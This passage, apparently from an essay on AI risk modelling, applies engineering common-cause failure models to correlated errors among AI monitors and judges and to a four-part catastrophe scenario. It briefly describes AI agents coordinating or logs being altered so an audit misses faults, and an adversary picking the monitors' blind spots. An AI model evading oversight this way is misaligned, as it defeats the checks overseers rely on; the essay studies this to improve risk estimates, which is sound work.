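No value of β fits both columns, because the beta factor describes a cause that always produces all of its possible effects, as when a flood covers the pump room and disables every pump. A model with T still lacks each prerequisite 30 per cent of the time. Among the engineers' methods, the binomial failure rate model fits T better, because its ordinary shocks give each component a separate chance of surviving.

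The difference grows with the number of prerequisites. With ten, the trait model gives a probability of 0.0071, while a beta factor of 0.3 gives 0.060. An analyst who used the beta factor would conclude that extra prerequisites do not make the scenario less likely, when each one removes 30 per cent of the remaining probability.

Kohli's panel allows the same test on real data. A beta factor fitted to the judges' typical error rate and average correlation implies that all nine would be wrong together on about 158 of the 1,000 items, but the actual number was 51.

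A model like Eckhardt and Lee's does much better. It assumes that each item has its own chance of misleading a judge, and that these chances vary smoothly from item to item, usually following a beta distribution (which is unrelated to the beta factor). Fitted to the same two figures, it predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 47 items. The calculation treats the judges as equally accurate, which they were not, but that alone can't explain the gap between 158 and 51. The judges seem to have found some items harder than others, rather than sharing a blind spot that made all of them wrong every time.

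Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their own value of 4.6 per cent has this problem. It is the highest chance of a universal miss that the data on pairs allow, and the true chance could be zero. If difficulty is spread smoothly across faults, nine reviewers would all miss a fault 0.94 per cent of the time, compared with 4.64 per cent under the beta factor. They recommend measuring panels of three or more, since the competing models give the same results for panels of two.

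### What engineers have and AI analysts lack

The beta factor works for pumps partly because the pumps in a group are alike, so one failure probability describes them all and a fraction of it has a clear meaning. The four prerequisites are a goal, two skills and a failure of safeguards, and their real probabilities would differ. If long plans had probability 0.8 and a failure of safeguards 0.05, a cause that always produced both could have a probability of at most 0.05. Thirty per cent of 0.8 is 0.24, which is too high. Tunctürk and colleagues avoid this contradiction by basing the fraction on the rarest event, but their method leaves out any cause shared only by the more common events.

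Plants also start the same pumps again and again, and their failures go into a database, whereas a developer releases a few models a year, each trained differently from the last. For some prerequisites, developers could reduce this shortage of data by running a monitor on thousands of test cases and recording what it misses. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the events these models describe have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented, so nobody can check a predicted probability of catastrophe against a record.

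Even a beta factor measured well on last year's monitors could be badly wrong for a new pair. The nuclear models rely on such ratios varying little between plants, but correlations between language models' errors are less stable. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were strongly correlated among three leading models, but hardly at all between leading models and small ones.

The biggest difference is that an intelligent adversary looks for gaps in the defences, as OscarD pointed out. Engineers estimate the beta factor from failures in ordinary operation, so it describes an average over them. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, the internal audit reveals an average of 3.0 per cent of faults across four kinds, but none of two of those kinds, because an operator could have altered the logs or the two agents could have coordinated. An adversary who knew this would choose one of those two.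 The relevant dependence is therefore that in the cases the adversary chooses, and it may be nearly complete even if the average is low.

Defenders also adapt, but Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one attack against one assumed set of defences. Developers who find a shared weakness may remove it within weeks, so a fixed ratio can also be too pessimistic.

### Using a rough factor anyway

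These objections are reasons not to treat a beta factor as a measurement. They matter less if the analyst uses it to find how much dependence it would take to change a decision. Most published models instead use a beta factor of zero, which nobody has measured either.

For the four-part scenario, the results are as follows:

| Beta factor | All four hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 |
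| 0.05 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.200 |

If the threshold is 1 in 100, the scenario passes only if β is below about 0.043. The analyst then has to defend only that upper bound, not a precise value. The bound would be a bold claim for four properties of one AI system and its safeguards, given that Ghanem and Al-Bander use 0.05 for an auditor that shares no learned component with the agent. If each prerequisite had probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, the scenario would pass at any β below about 0.2, which would be easier to defend.

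Reporting this break-even value is better than reporting a result for one chosen β, because a developer who wants to pass could choose a small β. It also meets a standard that Jackson and colleagues suggest for models that nobody can check against outcomes. An error in an input matters less if a large change in that input hardly alters the conclusion, but the reader needs to know if a small change would reverse the conclusion.

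The test works in only one direction because a beta factor cannot be negative, so it can't represent a trait that makes some prerequisites more likely and another less likely. In the earlier example where developers watch their most capable models more closely, the four-part scenario has a probability of 0.0017 despite strong dependence, and any β above about 0.001 would overstate it. An analyst with evidence of such an effect should build the network instead.

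It also helps to compare the decisions that different models support, even when their probabilities differ. Suppose a developer can either halve the chance of the shared cause or add a safeguard whose failure has the same probability and the same causes as the other prerequisites. Halving the chance of the shared cause cuts the scenario's probability from 0.060 to 0.030 in both the trait model and the model with a beta factor of 0.3. Adding the safeguard cuts it to 0.042 in the trait model but leaves it at 0.060 in the other. If the two measures cost the same, work on the shared cause is therefore the better choice under either model.
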